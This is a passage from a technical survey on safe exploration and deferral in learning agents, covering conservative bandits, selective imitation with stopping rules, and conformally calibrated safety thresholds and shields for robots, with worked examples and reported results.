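| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 | 500 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 9 | 4,500 |
| −10 | 10.45 | 209 | 104,500 |
| −1,000 | 1,000.45 | 20,009 | 10 million |
| no limit | no limit | no number is enough | the agent never experiments |

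The last row corresponds to the abstention model, where a single commit can do unlimited harm. No surplus can cover the worst case, so an agent that follows the budget rule always takes the default. If the agent wrongly assumes that harm is limited, it may experiment when one bad result could erase its entire surplus.

When losses have a limit, the timing of fallbacks matters. A simpler method than Conservative UCB would take the default until the surplus could cover all the regret that ordinary learning might cause. With ten alternatives, a million rounds and 95% confidence, that regret is about 7,500 if we ignore constants. If the surplus grows by 0.05 per round, the agent would have to wait 150,000 rounds before trying an alternative. Conservative UCB starts trying alternatives much earlier and returns to the default only when the surplus runs low. Wu and colleagues prove that the simpler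 method multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to it, and that some added regret is unavoidable.

### When a surplus cannot repair the damage

Under the budget rule, reward can offset any loss, so an agent with a large surplus is allowed to take a single terrible action. The rule may suit a company testing websites, but not a hospital.

Two papers use stricter versions of the constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's expected reward in that round, so surplus reward from earlier rounds cannot offset a later shortfall. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), motivated by health care and investment, applies the cumulative constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives and requires it to hold with certainty.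 Both methods still require some knowledge of how bad an untested action could be.

Irreversible actions cause a further problem. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a bad action in an MDP may lead to states from which even the baseline policy has difficulty recovering. The baseline's past returns then no longer predict its future returns, and the agent may be unable to rebuild its surplus.

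### Fallbacks that still teach the agent

In Conservative UCB, the agent learns nothing about the alternatives during a fallback round. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) avoids this problem in a setting where the agent shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Developers often use this kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item scores 1/2 and every other item scores between 0 and 1/2. The total score of the better items in each pair must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the baseline item's total.

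Let *g* be an upper limit on how far the proposed pair's average quality falls short of the best item's. The better of the two then scores at least 1/2 − *g*/4. The agent shows the pair if

surplus + 1/2 − *g*/4 − (1 − α) · (baseline's score) ≥ 0.

Suppose α = 0.05, the baseline scores 0.4 and *g* = 1. The pair's guaranteed score is 0.25 and the requirement is 0.38, so the agent needs a surplus of 0.13. Each fallback adds 0.02, so seven are enough.

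When the algorithm falls back on the baseline, it pairs it with a promising item it is uncertain about, because comparing the baseline with itself would give a random answer and teach the agent nothing. The constraint still holds, because it depends only on the better item, and the user's answer helps the agent judge later proposals. Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of fallbacks stays below a fixed limit however long the run lasts. For items whose quality depends linearly on *d* features, the regret is of order *d*√*T* plus a constant term, leaving out other factors and logarithms.

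They also show that the budget test has to match the type of feedback. An earlier test estimates the total quality of the items shown, but comparisons reveal only differences in quality. If the agent uses that test unchanged, its regret can grow in proportion to *T*, even when it knows the baseline's quality exactly.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds with 50 items per round and α = 0.05, an unconstrained learner's total score fell as low as 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always showing the baseline led to 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. The simulations used confidence margins that were tuned by trial and error and were far smaller than the theory requires, so the proofs do not cover these runs.

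### What each rule has to assume

The table compares these rules with the familiarity test from the earlier sections.

| Rule | What the agent checks | Who takes over | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | possible gain from the mentor over its own worst case | mentor | the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's policy |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | whether any hypothesis above η rules out the action | advisor | one of *N* hypotheses is true, and the advisor avoids traps |
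| Golden Handcuffs | expected value, including imagined losses | one of several mentors | the prior includes the true environment, and the mentors are safe |
| SOOPER | cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast | cautious policy | the model is calibrated, and the cautious policy is safe |
| Conservative bandits | surplus after a bad result | default action | the default has known slack, and losses have a limit |
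| Familiarity test | distance to a relevant remembered state | mentor | similar states carry similar risks, and the mentor's policy is learnable |

Known slack is the easiest assumption to check, because a company usually has years of records on its default. Those records can't show how much harm an untried action could do, so the limit on losses has to come from elsewhere. For example, a website can lose at most a visitor's business, but surgery has no such natural limit.

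It is much harder to guarantee that the prior contains the truth. If none of Kosoy's hypotheses describes a certain trap, the action that leads to it may be acceptable under all of them, and the agent will not delegate. A universal prior, which includes every computable environment, avoids this problem, but no computer can run an agent that uses one.

A model is calibrated if its actual errors stay within its stated margins. Designers can test this on recorded data, and conformal calibration is one way to set the margins. But SOOPER depends on the margins holding in states the robot has not yet visited, where there are no data to test them. If all of SOOPER's neural networks make the same mistake about an unfamiliar state, their predictions will agree, the penalty will be small and the robot will keep going.

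Wendl and colleagues justify such margins by assuming that the dynamics change smoothly and that the designer knows how smoothly. They express this assumption through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. With common kernels, the model's uncertainty is low near recorded data and rises with distance from that data. SOOPER's theory therefore still depends on a meaningful measure of distance, so a robot whose encoding does not reflect a sudden change in risk could fail for the same reason as one that uses a familiarity threshold.

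## Stopping when plausible policies disagree

An agent with a list of the policies an expert might be following can also decide when to defer without measuring distances or modelling its environment. If all the policies that fit the expert's demonstrations choose the same action, that must be the expert's action, however unusual the state is. If they disagree, the demonstrations have not settled what the expert would do, so the agent can stop.

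*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to selective imitation, in which an agent copies an expert but may stop partway through an episode.

### Demonstrations in one environment, recordings in another

The agent learns from two sets of recordings. The first, from a training environment, contains the expert's states and actions. The second, from a test environment, contains only states. The expert follows the same policy in both environments, but the dynamics may differ in any way. For example, a surgical robot might learn from a surgeon who operates at two hospitals. A console at the first hospital logs every command to the instruments, while the second has only video. The instruments respond differently at the second hospital, so the robot cannot reliably infer the commands from the video.

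An episode has *H* steps and a total cost of at most *C*. The agent does not know the costs. From the recordings, it has to produce a base policy and a rule for when to stop, and the pair must meet two requirements for some tolerance η:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the agent stops in at most a fraction η of episodes.
- Soundness: in the test environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops is at most η higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

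The difficulty is making an agent both sound and complete, since it can be perfectly sound by always stopping at the first step or perfectly complete by never stopping.

The problem extends earlier work on single predictions by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. They point out that no such guarantee is possible without unlabelled test inputs, even for a rule as simple as an interval on a line. Many intervals fit the training data, and an adversary could place every test input where the learner's choice is wrong. Unlabelled test inputs show which disagreements between plausible rules matter, although they don't reveal the right answers.

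### The stopping rule

When policies are deterministic, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Keep every policy on the list that matches the expert's action in every state of every demonstration.
2. Choose any one of these consistent policies as the base policy.
3. Use the state recordings from the test environment to choose a small set of other consistent policies, called validators.
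4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert goes left below some cutoff and right above it. In the demonstrations, the expert goes left at states up to 0.30 and right from 0.40 upwards, so every cutoff between these values is consistent with the data. The base policy has a cutoff of 0.35, and the two validators have cutoffs of 0.31 and 0.39. The agent stops between 0.31 and 0.39, where these policies disagree, and acts everywhere else. Even if no demonstration came near 0.95, the agent acts at that state because every consistent policy goes right, whereas a familiarity threshold would have made it defer.

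The rule can still miss mistakes. If the expert's cutoff is actually 0.305, the agent wrongly goes left at 0.307, and neither validator disagrees. How much this matters depends on how often test episodes pass through the gap between 0.305 and 0.31.

Using every consistent policy as a validator would catch every mistake, because the expert's own policy is among them. But if the consistent policies are numerous and varied, at least one will disagree with the base policy in almost any state that the demonstrations missed, and the agent will keep stopping even in the training environment. Using only a few validators avoids this. A policy that deviates from the expert in 5% of training episodes has less than a 1% chance of fitting 100 demonstrations, so any one consistent policy is unlikely to cause many needless stops, though each additional validator adds to the total.

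### Why a few validators are enough

The ideal validator is the expert's policy, which would stop the agent at its first mistake. The agent cannot identify which of the consistent policies is the expert's, but it can use a symmetry argument.

Suppose for now that the expert's policy is drawn at random from the consistent ones, and that the agent draws nine validators in the same way. On any test trajectory, each of the ten policies has a first step at which it disagrees with the base policy. The validators miss the agent's mistake only if the expert's policy disagrees before all nine validators do. Because all ten policies come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the earliest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/10. With *K* validators, the chance is at most 1/(*K* + 1). About 1/ρ validators are therefore enough to keep misses to at most a fraction ρ of trajectories,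 regardless of the episode length or the number of policies on the list.

The argument works for every way of drawing the expert at random. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single probability distribution over validators works against every consistent policy, which covers the real expert even though it is not a random draw. Goel and colleagues compute this distribution by simulating a repeated game in which one player looks for consistent policies that the current validators would catch too late, and the other responds with new validators.

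The guarantee holds on average over random sets of validators, so a single set might be poor. The algorithm therefore draws sets of about 2/η validators. Each set has at least an even chance of missing at most a fraction η of the recorded trajectories. For 95% confidence overall, the algorithm pools seven sets, which leaves at most a 1/128 chance that all seven are poor.

Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler argument for single predictions. Their algorithm, Rejectron, repeatedly looks for a consistent classifier that disagrees with the base classifier on many of the remaining test inputs, then rejects the inputs where the two disagree. Each round removes more than a fraction η of the original test set, so there can be at most 1/η rounds. The same counting would allow *H*/η validators for trajectories, because new validators can move each trajectory's stopping point earlier up to *H* times.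 The symmetry argument removes the factor of *H*.

The computation is still hard. The simplest version of the game keeps a weight for every consistent policy, which is impractical when there are many policies. Goel and colleagues also describe a version that relies on an optimiser for a less common learning problem, but say it is unclear whether one can be built in practice.

### How episode length affects the data needed

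A more obvious approach would be to run Rejectron separately for each step of the episode. The agent stops if the test for the current step rejects the state. Because a mistake at any step can ruin the episode, the error rates of all *H* tests add up. Keeping the expected loss below η then requires an error rate of order η/(*HC*) in each test. The number of examples a test needs grows with the inverse square of its error rate, so this method needs of order

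*H*² · *C*² · log|Π| / η²

trajectories, where |Π| is the number of policies on the list. The same addition causes trouble for detectors calibrated one state at a time, whose false alarms accumulate over an episode.

SeqRejectron checks only whether a policy deviates from the expert anywhere in the trajectory. A policy that deviates in 1% of episodes contradicts about 1% of demonstrations, regardless of episode length. SeqRejectron therefore needs on the order of *C*² · log|Π| / η² trajectories.

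The table compares the methods for a list of a million policies and η = 0.1, leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors. Costs are sparse if *C* stays fixed as episodes get longer, for example when the only cost is 1 for a crash. They are dense if every step can cost 1, so *C* = *H*.

| Episode length *H* | Separate tests, sparse costs | Whole trajectories, sparse costs | Whole trajectories, dense costs |
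|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 200 | 55 million | 1,400 | 55 million |
| 2,000 | 5.5 billion | 1,400 | 5.5 billion |

The numbers in the last column grow because η is a fixed amount of cost, so it becomes stricter as the largest possible cost rises. If the designer instead tolerates a loss of 10% of *C*, whole trajectories need about 1,400 recordings in every row.

The constants are large. For sparse costs with *C* = 1, a calculation from Theorem 1 of the paper gives about 460,000 state recordings from the test environment and 54,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence, with 392 validators. A surgeon who performs 1,000 operations a year would take 54 years to provide the demonstrations. For a given number of validators, the bound on regret depends only on the number of test recordings, and the bound on needless stops depends only on the number of demonstrations. A hospital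 with plenty of video but few command logs could therefore have a sound agent, but it would stop more often.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, had already used whole trajectories to analyse ordinary imitation, where the training and test environments are the same. Older bounds multiplied an average error per step by the number of steps, *H*. Counting deviations per trajectory removes the factor of *H* for a deterministic expert, as long as the same policy applies at every step. If the agent has to learn a separate policy for each step, log|Π| is a sum of *H* terms, so the bound depends on episode length again. This also holds for SeqRejectron.

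For a tolerance of η, ordinary imitation needs on the order of 1/η demonstrations, whereas selective imitation needs on the order of 1/η². Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for single predictions, the square is unavoidable when the test distribution can differ from the training distribution. Allowing for a change of environment therefore takes roughly ten times as much data at a tolerance of 0.1 and a thousand times as much at 0.001.

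Small tolerances matter because the guarantee applies to each episode separately, so the risk adds up across episodes. If a fatal error has a loss of 1, η = 0.1 allows up to ten extra deaths per 100 operations. To keep the total added risk over 1,000 operations below 10%, a hospital would need η = 0.0001, which raises the number of trajectories required from the table's 1,400 to 1.4 billion. SeqRejectron also requires independent episodes that each start afresh, so it does not apply to the single long runs that Plaut and colleagues study.

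### When the expert is not on the list

The guarantee so far assumes that the expert's policy is on the list. If it isn't, the demonstrations may rule out every policy. Even if some policies remain and agree on an action, that doesn't guarantee the expert would take it.

Goel and colleagues handle this with a version that penalises policies that contradict the demonstrations instead of deleting those policies. Let Δ be the probability that the best policy on the list deviates from the expert at some point in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. Even with unlimited data, the bounds on needless stops and on regret as a share of *C* are of order √Δ.

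A list that is nearly right at every step can still give a weak guarantee for whole episodes, because the chance of at least one difference from the expert grows with episode length. If the best policy differs from the expert at one step in 1,000, independently at each step, then Δ is 18% for an episode of 200 steps, and √Δ is 43%.

### A divergence budget for randomised policies

A single disagreement means little if the expert chooses actions at random, because two actions sampled from the same policy may differ. Two policies with slightly different action probabilities may be practically interchangeable at any one step but still lead to different results over a long episode.

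The version of SeqRejectron for randomised policies therefore keeps a running total. At each state, it compares the action probabilities of a validator, *p*, with those of the base policy, *q*, using the squared Hellinger distance

*d*²(*p*, *q*) = 1 − Σ √(*p*(*a*) · *q*(*a*)),

where the sum is over all actions *a*. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. The agent stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget, θ.

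For example, suppose there are two actions and θ = 0.1. If the base policy gives each action a probability of 50% and a validator always gives them 60% and 40%, each step adds about 0.005 to the total, and the agent stops at step 20. If the validator instead gives them 90% and 10%, the first step adds 0.106 and the agent stops there. If the threshold of 0.1 applied to each step separately, the agent would never stop in the 60–40 case. For deterministic policies, every distance is 0 or 1, so any θ below 1 is equivalent to the original rule.

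The base policy is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely, and the validators come from the policies that fit nearly as well. Apart from a small term for mistakes that the validators miss, regret is at most *C* · √(2θ). Keeping this bound to 0.1 with *C* = 1 requires a budget θ of at most 0.005, which is so strict that a single 60–40 disagreement would stop the agent. A stricter budget also leads to more needless stops in training, which only more demonstrations can reduce. The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/η⁴, compared with 1/η² for deterministic policies.

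Goel and colleagues prove that at least order 1/η³ demonstrations are needed, even for one-step episodes, if the base policy has to come from the list. In their construction, the expert slightly prefers one of two actions in each state, and the states that occur in the test environment make up only about a fraction 2η of training. An agent that stops in at most a fraction η of training episodes can therefore avoid only about half of the test states. In the rest, it has to identify the expert's preferred action. The preference is of size 4η, so detecting it takes order 1/η² observations of each state. Because these states are rare in training, collecting those observations multiplies the number of demonstrations by a further 1/η. It is still unknown whether the true rate is 1/η³ or 1/η⁴.

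In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use disagreement differently, for an agent that learns in a single run without resets and has a mentor available throughout. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability. For example, suppose the only actions are left and right, and one model gives left a probability of 70% while the only other model gives it 50%. The agent then goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

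In a simulation with about half a million models, that agent recommended restaurants to three clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked its mentor an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. It asked less often as it learned from the mentor's answers, whereas SeqRejectron's rule stays fixed once its agent starts work.

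### What happens after the agent stops

Soundness covers the agent's performance only until it stops. A surgical robot that halts with an artery half repaired has met the requirement if it performed as well as the surgeon up to that point. The guarantee is therefore useful only if stopping is safe or someone takes over.

If the expert takes over, the result for deterministic policies becomes much stronger, because the same bound on regret covers the whole episode. Unless the agent has made a mistake that the validators missed, it has done what the expert would have done, so the expert inherits a state it would have reached anyway. For randomised policies, Goel and colleagues prove a separate bound for when the expert takes over. It requires on the order of 1/η³ demonstrations if the expert's random choices hardly affect the total cost, and up to the order of 1/η⁴ otherwise.

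The more serious limitation is that completeness applies only in the training environment. No method can guarantee a low stopping rate in every test environment, because the demonstrations may contain nothing relevant to some of them. Goel and colleagues show that the stopping rate in the test environment is at most the bound for training plus the total variation distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments. This distance can be large even when the environments are similar. Suppose the only difference is that each step of a test episode has a 1% chance of an event that never happens in training. Over 200 steps, 87% of test episodes include at least one such event, so the bound on the stopping rate is at least 87%. Judging whole trajectories makes the data requirement independent of episode length, but this bound can still grow with it.

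The agent may almost always stop. In one of the paper's experiments, on a simulated pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96% of test episodes. The selection procedure makes such disagreement more likely because it searches for consistent policies that disagree on the test recordings.

A hospital could instead decide once whether to use the robot at the new site. But for single predictions, this coarser decision is not fundamentally easier to compute. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that any efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole test distribution can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs.

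Frequent stopping is acceptable if the expert is present and can continue from any step. This is plausible, because the state recordings exist only if the expert already works in the test environment. If the robot stops in every operation at the second hospital, the surgeon there carries on as before, so the hospital loses little, although it gains nothing from the robot. Frequent stopping would be unacceptable for a car on a motorway with nobody able to drive, or for a project that depends on the robot doing most of the work.

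The hospital can also use the handovers to make later ones less frequent. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds when labelled examples from any source are added, because the true rule still fits them. The same reasoning applies to SeqRejectron with deterministic policies. If the second hospital logs the surgeon's commands after each handover, it can add them to the demonstrations and rerun the algorithm. Each new command may rule out some of the policies whose disagreement made the robot stop.

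## Calibrating a threshold on recorded data

Engineers building a robot with a learned controller seldom have a complete list of the policies the expert might follow, or a distance they trust to track risk. They may have an unfamiliarity score, such as the disagreement among several neural networks, but its units have no inherent meaning, so a formula like *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) doesn't help them set a threshold on it. They usually do have recordings of the robot working normally, so they can compute the score on those recordings and set the threshold above most of the values.

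### The conformal rule

Split conformal calibration makes this procedure precise. The engineers keep some recordings out of training and compute one score for each. Let *m* be the number of these scores (in this section, *m* is not the trusted radius) and let α be the rate of false alarms they will tolerate. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the

⌈(*m* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *m* = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. The robot defers whenever a new score is higher.

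The rule assumes that the new score is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, five of which are above the 95th recorded score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 5% for any distribution of scores, and the rule can be used without knowing *L* or *n*.

A low α requires many recordings, because the rule gives a usable threshold only if *m* is at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for α = 0.05 and 999 for α = 0.001. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs at α = 0.05, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 values, and one unusual run can change it substantially. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1" and treats its error rate as approximate. The omission matters in small samples.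 With 30 recordings and α = 0.10, the correct threshold is the 28th-lowest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Without the "+ 1", the threshold is the 27th-lowest score and the rate is 12.9%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets and may not hold exactly for any particular one. With *m* = 99 and α = 0.05, the actual false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine in ten calibration sets.

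### Missed alarms

If the recordings show successful runs, a false alarm is a needless deferral in an ordinary situation, so the rule limits over-deferral. It doesn't limit missed alarms, because the calibration data contain no examples of what the robot ought to detect. A random score would satisfy the guarantee, with 5% false alarms, but would detect only 5% of dangers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which applies a similar method to language model outputs, proves that its limit on unnecessary interventions holds however bad the underlying estimate is; a bad estimate just leads to a more lenient threshold.

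The limit on false alarms also stops applying when conditions change. If a hospital fits its surgical robot with a new camera, every score might rise above the threshold even though the robot could still operate safely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* says that no method can rule out either kind of error in new situations without failure data or assumptions about those situations.

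Engineers who have recorded failures can use them to set a threshold that limits missed alarms. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that might spill a bottle. For each recorded spill, it finds the actions responsible and the failure probability the model had assigned to them. It then sets the threshold low enough that at most a fraction α of such actions would pass without an alarm. This limit applies only to spills like the recorded ones.

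A threshold calibrated to catch most dangerous states can result in deferring most of the time. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned policy runs a power grid and falls back on a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. The threshold allows 10% of the critical states in the calibration set to go undetected. At that setting, the fallback took over in 75.8% of test episodes and closed 94.0% of what the paper calls the critical constraint-cost gap.

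### From steps to whole episodes

A robot checks its score at every step, so false alarms accumulate. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Scores at neighbouring steps are rarely independent, so the actual chance could be anywhere from 5% to 100% with the same 5% rate per step.

The usual remedy is to calibrate on the largest score in each episode. An episode contains an alarm only if its largest score exceeds the threshold, so applying the conformal rule to 99 of these maxima limits false alarms to 5% of episodes, however long the episodes are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a threshold for each task this way, at the 90% quantile of the maxima. The drawbacks are a higher threshold and fewer data points, since a 100-step episode provides one score instead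 of 100.

A constant threshold can also be too loose for most of an episode. Suppose the surgical robot's uncertainty always peaks when the needle enters tissue. If that peak sets the threshold, a much more unusual rise during an easy part of the operation can go undetected. Some systems therefore vary the threshold with the typical score at each step. *SAFECAST* (2026) takes the average score of successful runs at each step and adds a fixed margin, while *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also widens the margin at steps where successful runs vary more. The conformal rule chooses the margin so that most calibration episodes stay below the threshold throughout. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that the bound for whole episodes no longer applies if each step's threshold is set separately.

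### Thresholds on a world model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter that uses a calibrated threshold to decide when a robot should abandon its planned action for a fallback. The robot has a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. Five or ten smaller networks make the same prediction, and the score measures how much their predictions differ beyond the noise each network predicts. If the score exceeds the threshold, the filter treats the outcome as a failure, even if the world model predicts a safe one. The filter also overrides actions that would leave the robot unable to avoid a failure or an unfamiliar state later. If even the fallback action has a score above the threshold,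 the robot should stop and ask for human help.

Seo and colleagues found the largest score in each run too noisy for calibration. It produced a threshold so loose that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions. They instead take the 95% quantile of the scores within each run and apply the conformal rule to those quantiles. This makes the threshold stricter but weakens the guarantee. In a 200-step run, ten steps can exceed the threshold without counting as an error, so the guarantee would allow a false alarm in every run.

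In one of their experiments, a simulated car moves at constant speed, and its training data include no examples of the dangerous region. They calibrated the threshold on 500 runs, then shifted it by 0.3 in each direction.

| Threshold | Safe states classified as safe | Unsafe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 stricter | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 looser | 98% | 43% |

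The looser threshold gains five points on safe states and loses 52 on unsafe ones. The calibrated value is good here, but a slightly looser one performs much worse on unsafe states. An engineer could not have learned this from the calibration, because the rule uses no unsafe states. A stricter threshold is clearly the better choice in this task when the right value is uncertain.

The authors do not give intervention and failure rates for the shifted thresholds, but they compare filters in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. For the filters that use an unfamiliarity score, they calibrated the threshold on held-out runs. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

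| Filter | Actions overridden | Failures | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 7% | 30% | 1% |
| Adds estimated data density | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Adds disagreement beyond noise | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| Adds total disagreement | 51% | 18% | 28% |

The share of overridden actions is far above the 5% used in calibration, partly because the filter intervenes before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state. Intervening more often generally prevents more failures, but the last filter prevents only slightly more than the one above it and leaves over a quarter of attempts unfinished. The best filters still allow nearly one failure in five.

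For a real robot playing Jenga, the authors had only 30 calibration runs and used α = 0.10. By the same reasoning, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%. The filter still worked well. When the authors replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, the filter overrode about 19% of actions and the tower fell in 8% of replays. A filter that considered only known failures overrode 8% of actions, and the tower fell in 82% of replays.

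### When an intervention does harm

A false alarm wastes effort, and it can also ruin an attempt that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies this in language-model agents. Suppose that intervening rescues a fraction *r* of the attempts that would have failed and spoils a fraction *d* of those that would have succeeded. If a fraction *p* would fail without help, intervening is worthwhile only when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or

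*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In a pilot study with one model, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent otherwise failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a small benefit. For an agent that usually succeeded, the same interventions would have done more harm than good, even with an accurate detector.

This gives engineers a better basis than convention for choosing α. If the fallback only pauses the robot, *d* is small and a strict threshold does little harm, but if it makes the robot let go of an artery, every false alarm is dangerous.

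### Safety margins recalibrated in each episode

Exchangeability is hard to justify for a robot that learns or faces changing conditions. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) study simulated robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between episodes. They point out that the states a policy visits also change within an episode, so early steps are not exchangeable with later ones.

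Their shield calibrates prediction errors. Before an action that might be dangerous, the agent samples several candidates and predicts where each would leave the robot and the nearest obstacle. An action passes if

predicted distance − required distance − 2 × error margin > 0.

The margin counts twice because both predicted positions may be wrong. If the predicted distance is 0.5 and the required distance is 0.2, the action passes with a margin of 0.1 but fails with a margin of 0.2. The agent picks one of the best candidates that pass. If none pass, it takes the candidate with the highest score, since it has neither a mentor nor a safe default.

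In each episode, the agent collects prediction errors during the first 100 steps without applying the margin. For a 2% error rate, the ordinary conformal rule would then select the 99th smallest error. The shield uses an adaptive version, which keeps adjusting the margin as new errors arrive. This helps the agent cope with an unfamiliar slippery floor. But the agent is unprotected for the first 100 steps, when it has the least information about the floor, and this would be unacceptable if a single collision were fatal.

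Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a safety violation is at most

δ + *q*(1 − δ),

where δ is the error rate of the margin and *q* is the average probability that no action passes. (The proof assumes that the adaptive margin really does achieve δ, and that the agent samples enough candidates to find a safe action if there is one.) With δ = 0.02, the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists and 6.9% if none exists at 5% of steps.

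Across eight combinations of robot and task, the full check ran on between 7% and 29% of steps. Safety improved unevenly when the shield was combined with a training objective that discourages risky actions and tested with different numbers of candidate actions. In one navigation task, the violation rate fell from 2.5% to between 2.0% and 2.3%. In a button-pressing task, it started at 1.7% and ended between 1.6% and 2.4%. The largest gain came with a different base algorithm on a task of circling within a boundary, where the rate fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%.

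### Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses two thresholds for robots that learn on real hardware, because a familiar action can be dangerous and the predicted risk of an unfamiliar one may be too low. One network estimates both the risk that an action will lead to a safety violation and how little evidence supports that estimate. If either number reaches its threshold, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over until the robot proposes acceptable actions again.

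The risk and uncertainty thresholds were both set once, before learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They were 0.65 and 0.45 for a task in which a robot arm plugs in a USB connector, and 0.44 and 0.56 for pulling a block from a stack. Moving both by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task. The paper doesn't report how the same change affected unsafe events, which would be more informative about safety. It also offers no formal guarantee.

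Calibrating on data that included failures did not prevent missed alarms in new conditions. The table compares detection in the original conditions with detection in changed scenes, for example with added distracting objects or rearranged cables.

| Task | False alarms, original | False alarms, changed | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stack | 6% | 12% | 8% | 27% |
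| Nut on a peg | 17% | 17% | 34% | 52% |
| USB connector | 14% | 9% | 18% | 43% |

In the USB task, false alarms became less common, but missed failures more than doubled. An operator who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the system was improving.

Using both thresholds still helped considerably. During three hours of learning on the USB task, the robot caused an average of 15 unsafe events, compared with 32 when it used only the risk threshold and 56 with no recovery policy. Its final success rate was 83%, against 66% with the risk threshold alone. Over all three tasks, the combination led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone, so uncertainty was the weaker signal on its own. Even with both thresholds, the robot caused an unsafe event every 12 minutes on average in the USB task, which is tolerable there but would not be if the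 robot were working on a patient.

### Spending a safety budget

The thresholds in SEVI stay fixed while the robot works. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes one that changes at every step. The designer sets a budget *B* for the total safety cost of a run of *T* steps. If the agent has spent *C* after *t* steps, the threshold for the next action is

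(*B* − *C*)/(*T* − *t*) × *g*,

where *g* is a factor of at most 1 that shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. An action whose estimated cost is higher gives way to a safer one.

For example, let *B* = 10 and *T* = 1,000. In light traffic (*g* = 1), the threshold starts at 0.01. If the agent has used 8 by the halfway point, the threshold drops to 0.004. If the agent has used only 1, the threshold rises to 0.018, and dense traffic with *g* = 0.5 would halve that to 0.009. Each action can use at most an equal share of what remains, so the total never exceeds *B*, provided that the cost estimates are right and an action within the threshold is always available.

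In four simulated driving tasks, the method reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the result does not show whether a changing threshold works better than a fixed one. Tomashevskiy also reports no intervention rates, so it is unclear how much of the driving the original policy still did.

### Calibration and the length of the run

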